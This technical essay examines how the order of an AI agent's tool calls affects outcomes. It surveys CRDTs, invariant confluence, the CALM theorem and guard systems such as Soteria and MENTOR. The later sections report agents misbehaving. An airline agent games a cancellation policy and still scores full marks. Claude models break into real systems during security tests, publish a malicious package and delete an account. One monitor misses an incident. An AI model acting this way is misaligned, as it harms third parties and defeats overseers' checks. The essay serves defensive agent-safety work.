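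Cordon stopped the risky action in all 45 test workflows, while defences based on existing products did so in 14. When a simulated user approved every request, Cordon increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including time spent waiting for approval. Token use fell by about a quarter, which Chen and colleagues attribute to ending unsafe runs early. Every workflow contained something risky, so ordinary tasks may not show the same saving.

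Once a message leaves the outbox, Cordon can only record it and help compensate for it. *Agentic Transaction*, by Sun, Wang and Li (2026), has the same limit. It describes a group of agent actions whose effects should appear together or not at all, but its guarantee of reversal covers only the recoverable effects.

Even if a payment was held before it was sent, the agent may pay again if the bank's reply gets lost, so the payment needs an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognize a repeat. After a crash, Cordon does not resend a released message unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a wrapper that checks whether a call has had its intended effect, instead of relying on the reply alone.

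In the contractor's plan, sharing the folder counts as irreversible, like sending the emails. The agent can withdraw the client's access later, but it can't take back a salary sheet that the client has downloaded. If the system treats the plan as one group and holds the sharing until the reversible calls have finished, the agent removes the sheet before it shares the folder, which is the correct order. Deleting the account is reversible if the tool first saves the account and its files. If the tool can't do that, the system has to hold the deletion too.

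Atomix then releases the two final steps one at a time. If the sharing succeeds and the deletion keeps failing, the client has access but the account is still open. Atomix can stop there and report which step took effect. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that guaranteeing both steps or neither would require support from the services, for example by letting an agent reserve each action first and confirm them all at the end. Most email servers and web services don't offer anything like this.

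## Can tools be built so that order does not matter?

Locks, notices and delayed final steps manage calls that clash, but a tool's designer can sometimes remove the clash by changing what the calls do. The best-developed examples come from databases that keep copies of the same data on several machines, because those copies may receive the same updates in different orders.

### Copies that always agree

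Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) keep copies of the same data in agreement whatever order the updates arrive in. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça et al., 2011) describes two forms.

In the state-based form, each copy changes on its own and occasionally sends its whole state to another copy, which merges it with its own state. If x ⊔ y is the result of merging x and y, the merge must have three properties:

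- **Commutative:** x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x, so it doesn't matter which state comes first.
- **Associative:** (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z), so it doesn't matter which states merge first.
- **Idempotent:** x ⊔ x = x, so merging the same state twice does no harm.

Updates must also only add to the state, meaning that merging an old state into a newer one changes nothing. The simplest merge of this kind takes the larger of two numbers. With such a merge, messages can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order, and some can get lost, as long as newer states eventually get through. *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) discusses this case.

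A counter needs a little more care. Suppose copies A and B both start at 0, A adds 5 and B adds 4. If the merge takes the larger number, the result is 5 and B's update is lost. If it adds the numbers, the result is 9, but a repeat of A's message would raise it to 14. Both problems go away if every copy keeps a separate total of the additions made at each copy. A then holds (5, 0) and B holds (0, 4). The merge takes the larger number in each position, giving (5, 4), and the counter's value is the sum, 9. Repeating the merge changes nothing. A second list of the same kind can record subtractions.

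In the operation-based form, copies send updates such as "add 5" instead of whole states. Two updates must commute if each copy made its own before receiving the other's. The messages are smaller, but the network has to deliver each one exactly once, after any updates it might depend on. Shapiro and colleagues prove that each form can simulate the other.

Both forms provide *strong eventual consistency*, which means that every update eventually reaches every copy, and any two copies that have received the same updates are in equivalent states. Ordinary eventual consistency is weaker because a system may apply an update and later undo it because of a conflict. A CRDT never has to undo an update this way, so each copy can accept updates even when it is cut off from the others.

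### A convention decides the winner

Some updates do not commute naturally, and the designer has to make them commute by adding a rule. Suppose two copies of a list of approved clients both contain Acme. A manager removes Acme from one copy while an agent, having just processed a new contract, adds Acme to the other. The two changes happen without knowledge of each other, and there are several ways to merge them:

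| Design | What it stores | Is Acme approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase set | Everything ever added, and everything ever removed | No, and nobody can add it again |
| Observed-remove set | A unique label for each addition; a removal cancels only the labels it has seen | Yes, because the new label survives |
| Last writer wins | The time of the latest change | It depends on the clocks |

All three designs make the copies agree, but the answer they agree on depends on the design. For permissions, letting removal win seems safer, because a client who is wrongly shut out can complain, while one who wrongly gets in can download files. For a shopping list, losing an addition may be worse. The designer has to make this choice in advance for every future clash.

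### When the copies agree on a wrong answer

Suppose two copies of a bank account both show 100, and each receives a request to withdraw 60. Each copy checks its own balance and approves the request. When they merge, the counter correctly includes both withdrawals:

100 − 60 − 60 = −20.

The copies have converged, but the bank has paid out money the account did not have. This can happen because the checks that allowed the subtractions do not commute, even though the subtractions themselves do, as we saw earlier in the account's commutativity conditions.

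Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give a test for such cases, called invariant confluence. It starts from an invariant, such as "the balance is never negative", and a set of operations. Suppose that two copies start from the same valid state and apply operations separately, each keeping its own state valid. If the merged state

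D₁ ⊔ D₂

is also valid in every such case, the operations are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can then keep the invariant, answer every request and bring its copies together without any coordination, and that otherwise no system can. The reason is that a copy cut off from the others cannot know whether they have already approved a clashing request. It must either wait or risk breaking the invariant.

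The answer depends on the combination of invariant and operation:

| Invariant | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| The balance is never negative | Deposit | Yes |
| The balance is never negative | Withdraw | No |
| Every ID is unique | Create a record with a particular ID | No |
| Every ID is unique | Let the system pick an ID from the copy's own range | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
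| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees | Yes |

Neither this test nor commutativity implies the other. Two subtractions commute but can break the invariant. A sale and a report on the day's sales do not commute, because the report includes the sale only if the sale comes first. They are still safe together if the only rule is that every sale in the report must belong to a known customer.

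The test also shows why it is dangerous for a colleague to add a salary sheet to folder F while an agent shares F with a client. If F starts out private and contains no salary sheet, either change alone preserves the invariant "no client can open a salary sheet", but both together break it, so the two calls need coordination. Removing a sheet and withdrawing a client's access need no coordination, because neither can expose anything.

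Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark based on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its 12 invariants needed no coordination. The other two required consecutive order numbers, so the system gave each order a temporary label and assigned its real number in one quick step at the end. The system handled 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best. But the test protects only invariants that someone has written down, and Bailis and colleagues advise using serializable transactions instead if the list may be incomplete.

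### Conclusions that new information cannot undo

The CALM theorem approaches the same question through what a program concludes from partial information. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program P is monotonic if, for any sets of inputs S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T),

which means that more input can add conclusions but never withdraw any. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain the theorem, which Ameloot and colleagues proved formally: a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic.

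Two tasks on a network of machines illustrate the difference. To find a deadlock, the machines look for a cycle of transactions that are waiting for one another. A machine that finds a cycle can report it immediately, because later information from other machines cannot make the cycle disappear. To clear out unused data, the machines look for objects that nothing refers to. A machine that finds no reference to an object cannot safely delete it, because a machine it has not yet heard from may hold one. The file deletion in ShiftGuard went wrong in a similar way, when another program added a reference at the same moment.

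Some of an agent's conclusions remain true whatever it learns later, such as "This folder contains a salary sheet that someone once uploaded." Others, such as "No copy of this file exists elsewhere," are safe only if the agent has checked everywhere a copy could be.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes and identifies which decisions need coordination. These decisions, called *commitments*, permanently rule out outcomes that were still possible. Suppose three people vote between two candidates. Once two votes for the same candidate have arrived, announcing the winner is safe. If the first two votes are split, "no majority yet" is safe as an interim answer, but closing the polls is a commitment because it rules out a win for either candidate. A commitment needs no coordination if only one participant has the right to make it, so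 one way to avoid coordination is to give each record a single owner that determines the order of all changes to it.

### Dividing a limit in advance

Escrow reduces coordination over a shared limit by dividing the limit into shares. In an example from Bailis and colleagues, five servers manage a balance of $100, and each may pay out $20 without contacting the others, so together they can never overspend. A server that uses up its share has to contact the others for more.

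For the two withdrawals of 60, escrow might give each copy a share of 50. Both copies would then refuse, which prevents the overdraft but also blocks a withdrawal that the account could cover. To approve one, a copy would have to borrow 10 from the other, so escrow makes coordination rarer but does not eliminate it.

Escrow suits agents that know roughly what they need. The agent that overspent its €1,500 travel budget could have reserved €900 for the flight and €600 for the hotel. The €700 hotel would then have exceeded its reservation whichever booking came first, and the agent would have had to find a cheaper one. The method works only for quantities that can be divided, such as money, seats or storage, and not for permissions such as the right to delete an account.

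### Coding agents in a shared document

Two recent systems let coding agents work on CRDTs. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes up to five agents editing one document. A first agent writes an outline with gaps. Each of the others claims a gap by writing its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts work if its name is still there. When two agents claim the same gap, a fixed rule keeps only one name.

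Pugachev ran each of six small web-programming tasks 50 times with agents in parallel and 50 times in sequence, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. No merge failed. Parallel agents wrote a tic-tac-toe game 21% faster, but they took 39% longer on a program that visualizes algorithms and 13% longer on average. On the three tasks where they were slower, they also wrote 82% to 189% more code, so coordination may account for only part of the delay.

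A successful merge guarantees that every copy has the same text, but the program may still not work. Two agents can declare the same variable twice or expect different types of data. Pugachev estimates from an inspection of 60 trials that 5–10% had such semantic conflicts. However, he also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Any average of those two rates is at least 20%, so the 5–10% estimate may be far too low.

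The claiming procedure may also have a gap. Pugachev's proof that only one agent can win assumes that all copies agree by the second look. But he reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds, and 200 milliseconds for the slowest 5%. Two agents could therefore each look again before the other's claim arrives, and both start work.

Keeping every contribution can make a text worse. When several of Khan's agents wrote to one shared text, all of the results contradicted themselves if the system preserved every agent's work, compared with 85.6% if later writes replaced earlier ones.

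### Reserving files before editing

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) adds explicit coordination to a CRDT. Its agents share a set of files and can post messages, see what the others are doing and reserve a file. The reservation tool checks whether a file is free and assigns it in one step, so two agents cannot both reserve it. Cho and Lee calculate that without reservations, two agents choosing independently among five files would pick the same one 20% of the time. For four agents, the same formula gives an 81% chance that at least two pick the same file.

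The clearest benefit was that agents gave up less often. A single agent working on a hard task sometimes wrote one short file and stopped. Across four programming tasks and three models, this happened in 31% of runs with one agent and 5% with two agents in AgentRoom. Adding a second agent could by itself explain part of the drop, because if two agents each independently gave up 31% of the time, both would give up in only about 10% of runs.

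A comparison on one task, an accounting system for several currencies, helps to separate the effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code, and a language model scored it from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate workspaces, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT only | 0.575 | 11 |
| Two agents, shared CRDT and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
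| Two agents, full AgentRoom | 0.669 | 14 |

Without coordination, a second agent lowered the score, because one agent's version of a file could silently replace the other's. The CRDT prevented that loss, and the average was highest with the coordination tools. The samples are too small to say how much each part contributed. The average fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

Cho and Lee also tried letting agents announce their claims in ordinary messages. In one of two runs, both agents announced claims at the same time, neither noticed the clash, and the resulting program passed no tests. All seven runs with the reservation tool succeeded.

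The reservations are advisory, so an agent can still edit a file it has not reserved. Runs with at least one such edit scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.58 for runs with none. This may be because some of those edits repaired a teammate's mistake, and a strict lock would have blocked the repair.

### Rejecting every clash

The simplest way to remove the effect of order is to reject all requests that clash. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated grid where six agents may try to move at once. All the agents choose a move from the same snapshot, and the system then settles the moves by one of five rules. The study tried all 720 orders of the requests in eight situations under each rule, for a total of 28,800 trials. Handling requests one by one led to as many as six different outcomes in the same situation. The other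 four rules compare all the requests before moving any agent. They always gave the same outcome in a given situation, provided that any priorities were fixed beforehand.

Longer tests measured whether the agents reached their goals:

| Rule | Six agents at a doorway | Four agents visiting a shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every clashing request | 31.25% | 0% |
| One by one, in order of arrival | 89.58% | 100% |
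| Priority by fixed ID | 91.67% | 100% |
| Priority by random ticket | 90.28% | 100% |
| Priority in rotation | 88.89% | 100% |

When the system rejected all conflicting moves, agents kept trying to enter the same square and none got in. At the doorway, 69% of agents failed at least eight times in a row, compared with 4% to 8% under the other rules. A priority rule also makes arrival order irrelevant, but it lets one agent through.

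The agents followed a simple script, so they did not negotiate or wait as language models might. Chen, Ye and colleagues found no valid requests for the same square in recordings of earlier runs with language models, so the size of the problem for real agents is unknown. The principle still applies to tools. If a bank refused both withdrawals of 60, their order would not matter, but neither supplier would get paid.

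### What a tool designer can change

The payment to the contractor shows how much a new interface can do. With the original tools, the result is 1,080 or 1,100 depending on the order. Instead of overwriting the figure, the tools could append entries to a list, each with a unique ID and a type:

- a17: extra pay, 200
- a18: withholding, 10%

Payroll then calculates the payment from the complete list:

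payment = (base + extra pay) × (1 − withholding rate) + expenses.

With a base of 1,000, the result is 1,080 in either order. If the 200 repays expenses, the agent labels the entry as an expense repayment, and the result is 1,100 in either order. The company has to decide on the formula once, and the agent states what the money is for instead of conveying it through the order of its calls.

The IDs also serve as idempotency keys, so if the agent sends a17 again after a timeout, the list still contains it only once. Appending also prevents lost updates like those in Letta's shared plan. But the list keeps growing. Shapiro and colleagues note that removing old entries requires some coordination, although it can wait until the system is less busy.

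The actual payout must still come after both entries. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a solution for online shopping, where adding and removing items can be made to commute but neither commutes with checkout. The checkout request includes a manifest, a list of the IDs of all the updates that came before it, and each server waits to process the checkout until it has processed those updates. A payout request that lists a17 and a18 would work the same way.

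Deleting the account could use a manifest too. The agent would ask the tool to delete the account once folder F contains complete copies of the listed files. If a tool runner started the deletion before the copy, the deletion would wait or return an error, and the files would survive.

In the salary sheet example, the check and the action need to happen in one call, such as "share F if it contains no salary sheet". If the agent makes this call while the sheet is still in the folder, the call fails and exposes nothing. The service must also refuse to add a salary sheet to a folder that a client can already open. It can enforce both rules without consulting other systems if it alone controls the folder's contents and access. For simple records, a standard mechanism already exists. Khan points out that since 1999, web requests have been able to include a condition that allows a write only if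 the record's version has not changed.

A developer who uses another company's tool usually cannot change it, but can put a wrapper around it that adds IDs, manifests and checks. The wrapper covers only the calls that pass through it, so it would not stop a colleague from adding a salary sheet by hand. It also leaves a gap between its check and the service's action, during which the data can change.

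## Which harms does the analysis miss?

Commutativity analysis misses any harm that occurs in every order, because it compares the results of different orders only with one another, not with what the company wants. For example, the redesigned payment tools give the same pay in any order, even if they pay the wrong contractor, so the analysis would not detect that mistake.

### Harm in every order or in none

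Let out(π) be the outcome of running a plan's calls in the order π, meaning the final state and everything the calls returned. Let H be the set of harmful outcomes. Suppose a checker has shown that all the orders a plan permits are equivalent:

out(π) = out(π′) for any two permitted orders π and π′.

If every permitted order of a plan's steps leads to the same outcome, the harm occurs in all of those orders or in none. The checker raises no warning in either case, so a plan without warnings may still be harmful.

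A plan with only one call has no pairs to compare, so an agent can delete a company's main database without triggering a warning. Better footprints would not help. Suppose two plans differ only in who gets access to folder F, with one sharing it with the right client and the other with the wrong one. The same pairs of calls conflict in both, so the checker treats the two plans alike.

The proof covers only harms that depend entirely on the outcome. It misses harms that happen between calls, such as a client opening the salary sheet before the agent removes it.

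The converse fails too, because many pairs that do not commute are harmless. If two agents post updates in a team chat, the order of the messages depends on who posts first, but usually nobody minds. All four combinations occur:

| | Result depends on the order | Result is the same in every order |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Copying the contractor's files and deleting the account | Sharing F with the wrong client |
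| **Harmless** | Posting two updates in a team chat | Copying the files and adding 200 to the payment |

The analysis shows whether the order of the steps changes the result (the table's columns), but the company cares about whether the plan causes harm (the rows). Even when order matters and there is harm (the top left cell), choosing an order may not remove the harm. The Puppet script meant to remove Perl and install Go failed in both orders, although the two results differed.

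### Wrong targets and forbidden goals

The simplest harm the analysis misses is a correct sequence of calls aimed at the wrong person, file or goal. Including approvals in footprints helps when an approval lapses partway through the plan, but not when the approval never covered the action.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from a simulated airline. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which the airline's policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled both. The policy did not permit this workaround, and the agent never checked whether the customer had already taken any of the flights. The agent still got full marks on the benchmark because the final database matched the expected one.

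The upgrade and the cancellation probably do not commute, since an airline is unlikely to upgrade a cancelled reservation. But the workaround requires the upgrade to come first, and a plan that puts it first would pass the audit because it states the order.

### Leaks that follow the order of the work

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asked for every step. The user asks an agent to set up a software project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key to an online service, so publishing the project leaks the key. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5.

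A footprint test would flag the pair, because copying writes to the project and publishing reads it. The audit would then require an order. The sensible choice is to copy first, since the user wants the file in the published project, but that order leaks the key. Publishing first keeps the key private only by leaving the file out. With the salary sheet, by contrast, removing it before sharing the folder both prevents the leak and completes the task. When the leaked data is part of the work itself, the agent must read it before sending it, so the data flow requires the harmful order.

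Adam and colleagues propose a defence that checks effects instead of order. Their system analyzes a tool's source code to list what the tool can do to files and the network, which gives something close to a footprint. Tool developers also wrap each of these effects in a small sandbox that checks it as it happens. Before each call, a policy determines what that call may do. If the configuration file contains a key, the policy can hide the file from the publishing command, so the rest of the project is still published. If the file contains only harmless settings, the policy allows the command to publish it.

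The researchers replayed three recorded scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Their system made the right decision in all six cases. The code analysis alone was right in five, and a single sandbox around all the tools was right in three, no better than no protection. But the prototype must be given the right policy for each request, and the researchers made the agent aware of whether the file was sensitive. The test therefore shows that the system can enforce a good policy, without showing whether it can recognize a secret.

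### Harm that adds up

Suppose an agent can pay up to £100 without approval, and it makes 30 payments of £90 to the same supplier. Each payment is within the limit. Any two of them commute, and the supplier receives £2,700 whatever the order. The plan passes a check on single calls and a check on pairs because the problem is the total. Li, He and colleagues (2025) found more generally in *STAC* that tool calls that each appear harmless can add up to serious harm.

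As with the overspent travel budget, the order of the payments matters only if a tool enforces a limit on the total. If no tool does, additional payments increase the harm, but the analysis doesn't produce any additional warnings.

### Would another order have prevented real break-ins?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret piece of text, called a flag, on a fictional company's machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. These cases are a useful test of the argument because nobody designed them to illustrate it.

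In the first case, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

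Most of these steps used the result of an earlier one, so few other orders were possible. The agent could have reordered some calls, such as its attempts to register with different email providers, but the package would still have been unsafe to publish.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Here too, the model had to gain access before it could take anything. The plan lacked a step to find out whether the company had agreed to the test, and reordering the existing steps would not add one.

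A model that investigates before it attacks can still cause harm if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it finds. When an internal research model's target went offline, the model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica and broke into neighbouring systems. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to a separate copy of the model, that copy judged 66% of it to point to the real internet. The original had read only 31% of it that way during the run.

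This model stopped later, after it came across the name of a real company. It might have caused less harm if it had seen the name before the break-in, but it found the name while exploring neighbouring systems after it had broken in, so the two steps could not have been swapped. Stopping was also partly luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays when Anthropic reran it from that point.

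The fourth case did include a mistake that an order check might have found. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. A checker whose footprints included addresses could have flagged this change, because every later call to the target depended on the address. The model then tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work, and the model eventually broke into another organization's machine. If the target had stayed reachable, the model might not have broken into that machine, but no reordering of the later calls would have made the break-in acceptable.

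None of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule that software enforces at every call does not become less effective in later turns. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough either. One of Anthropic's monitors missed this incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

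### Rules for states, sequences and data

To catch harms that do not depend on order, someone has to describe what is harmful or what is required. Three kinds of rule cover most of the examples so far:

- **An invariant** restricts every state. "The total paid to one supplier this month is at most £500" catches the 30 small payments.
- **A temporal rule** restricts the sequence of calls. "Before cancelling a reservation, check that the customer has not taken any of its flights" catches one of the airline agent's violations.
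- **A flow rule** restricts where data can come from or go. "Nothing from a private file may reach a public site" catches the leaked key.

Invariant confluence also starts from a written invariant, but it does not test whether a plan obeys it.

Temporal rules can matter even when the calls commute. Suppose the airline's cancellation tool does not check whether a flight has already left. Checking the flights and cancelling the reservation then commute, because the check returns the same answer and the reservation ends up cancelled in either order. But the check is useful only if it comes first, since its answer should determine whether the agent cancels. Commutativity analysis assumes that both calls will be made, so it allows either order.

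### Proving that a plan follows the rules

He and colleagues built a system, Soteria, that checks temporal and flow rules both before and during a run. For the airline, one rule is

for every cancellation c, there is a check c′ such that c′ ≺ c, both concern the same reservation, and c′ found that no flight had been taken,

where ≺ means "comes before". The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the company's policies and tool descriptions into formal rules and tool contracts. People then check and correct them.
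2. For each task, the agent writes its plan as a small program with branches, such as "if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, cancel; otherwise, refuse".
3. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, examines every path through the plan. It tests whether each call meets its contract, whether the plan could get stuck, and whether every path obeys the rules.
4. If the proof fails, the agent receives the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main experiments.
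5. During the run, a monitor tests each proposed call against the rules and blocks any violation. The agent can then use the plan to find another way forward.

A plan that looks up a reservation, calculates its age and cancels it would fail verification at step 3, because no path includes the flight check. The verifier can find this without running the plan. Soteria can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a monitor that only blocks calls cannot ensure.

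For flow rules, Soteria records which tools' results contributed to each value in the plan. If the agent calculates a refund from a reservation's price, the refund carries a label from the reservation tool. An invented figure has no such label and fails the check. The label identifies the tool but not the call, so if the agent has looked up two reservations, the verifier may accept a refund for one that was calculated from the other's price.

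He and colleagues tried Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table gives the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Best result without Soteria | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and command line | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model broke a rule in any task. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that the researchers used to count them. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. It is more informative that agents completed more tasks despite the restrictions, though not in every case. On the third group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without any guard, if violations are ignored, and fewer with Soteria. The rules or the planning therefore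 prevented some work. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and only three chances to revise a plan, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%. AgentSpec, which only monitors calls, reached 48.0%, and the difference is too small to show which is better.

Checking the plan was not enough by itself, because the agent can depart from it. On the airline tasks, adding the proof step reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. The monitor eliminated the rest. The proofs also assume that the tool contracts are accurate and that the plan contains no loops.

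The analysis misses harms that the wording of its rules allows. The two airline rules on cancellation require that, before cancelling, the agent has checked the flights and has looked up the reservation and found a valid ground for cancelling, such as a business-class cabin. An agent that upgraded the cabin to business class, looked up the reservation again, checked the flights and then cancelled would satisfy both rules. To prevent this, someone would have to add a rule about upgrades made in order to cancel.

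### Blocking a call and suggesting another

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a system that guides an agent during a run without requiring a complete plan. In their main example, a company's travel manual requires employees to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat left. The first rule becomes

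¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance,

where ¬ means "not" and W means roughly "until". No booking can take place until the agent has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it can never book. MENTOR applies the rule separately to each route, so checking one trip does not permit another. It also treats the requested booking as a duty that stays open until a booking succeeds.

Before a task begins, MENTOR turns the rules into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. It marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progress if it helps complete a duty. A separate solver checks each call's arguments, such as the seat class.

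Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. If the agent tries to book at once, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed. If the agent then tries to book business class, MENTOR blocks that too and suggests economy. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished before it has booked anything. Without such advice, agents under other guards often kept repeating a blocked call.

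Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if all five runs passed the benchmark's evaluator. With GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised the success rate from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the retail rate rose only from 23% to 26%. These scores are well below Soteria's perfect record on rules, but the test was harder because the evaluator was separate from MENTOR's rules and each task had to succeed five times.

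Again, a language model translates the manual into rules. A second model writes example runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden, and the two revise their work until the rules match the labels or the attempts run out. The rules can match the labels and still be wrong, since both models may misread the manual in the same way. At run time, another model turns free text into facts such as "the trip is not urgent", and an error there can lead to the wrong decision. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it would not stop an agent from revealing a secret in its reply to a user.

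### Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for

The best argument for commutativity analysis is that it needs no definition of harm. He et al. needed 98 rules for their three sets of tasks, and each set took a few hours of work. A rule-based checker would let an agent delete the contractor's account before copying the files unless a rule forbade it. A footprint test flags the pair without any information about why the files matter. Likewise, without a description of what each program was for, Rehearsal found a bug in a Puppet script that nobody had noticed, and EthRacer found hundreds of bugs that earlier tools had missed.

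Someone still has to supply the footprints and judge the warnings. But the footprints describe the tools rather than the task, so a company can reuse them for goals nobody foresaw.

The analysis can also find faults in a run that obeys every rule. The airline rule requires a check before cancellation that no flight has been taken, but it does not limit how long before. If a flight leaves between the check and the cancellation, the run still obeys the rule, even though the result of the check is out of date. The analysis would detect this stale read if it treated the departure as a write to the flight's status.

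Using both methods can reduce the work as well as the number of missed harms. If all the orders of a plan are equivalent, a checker needs to test a rule about the outcome on only one of them, because the opening proof guarantees the same result for the others. For example, the checker could add up the 30 payments once and reject the whole plan.

This shortcut does not work for temporal rules, because one of two equivalent orders can obey a rule while the other breaks it. The airline's rule requires checking the flights before cancelling, so checking them afterwards breaks it even if the two calls commute. The checker can handle this by treating any two calls as conflicting if a rule mentions their order. It then tests the rule on each order separately.
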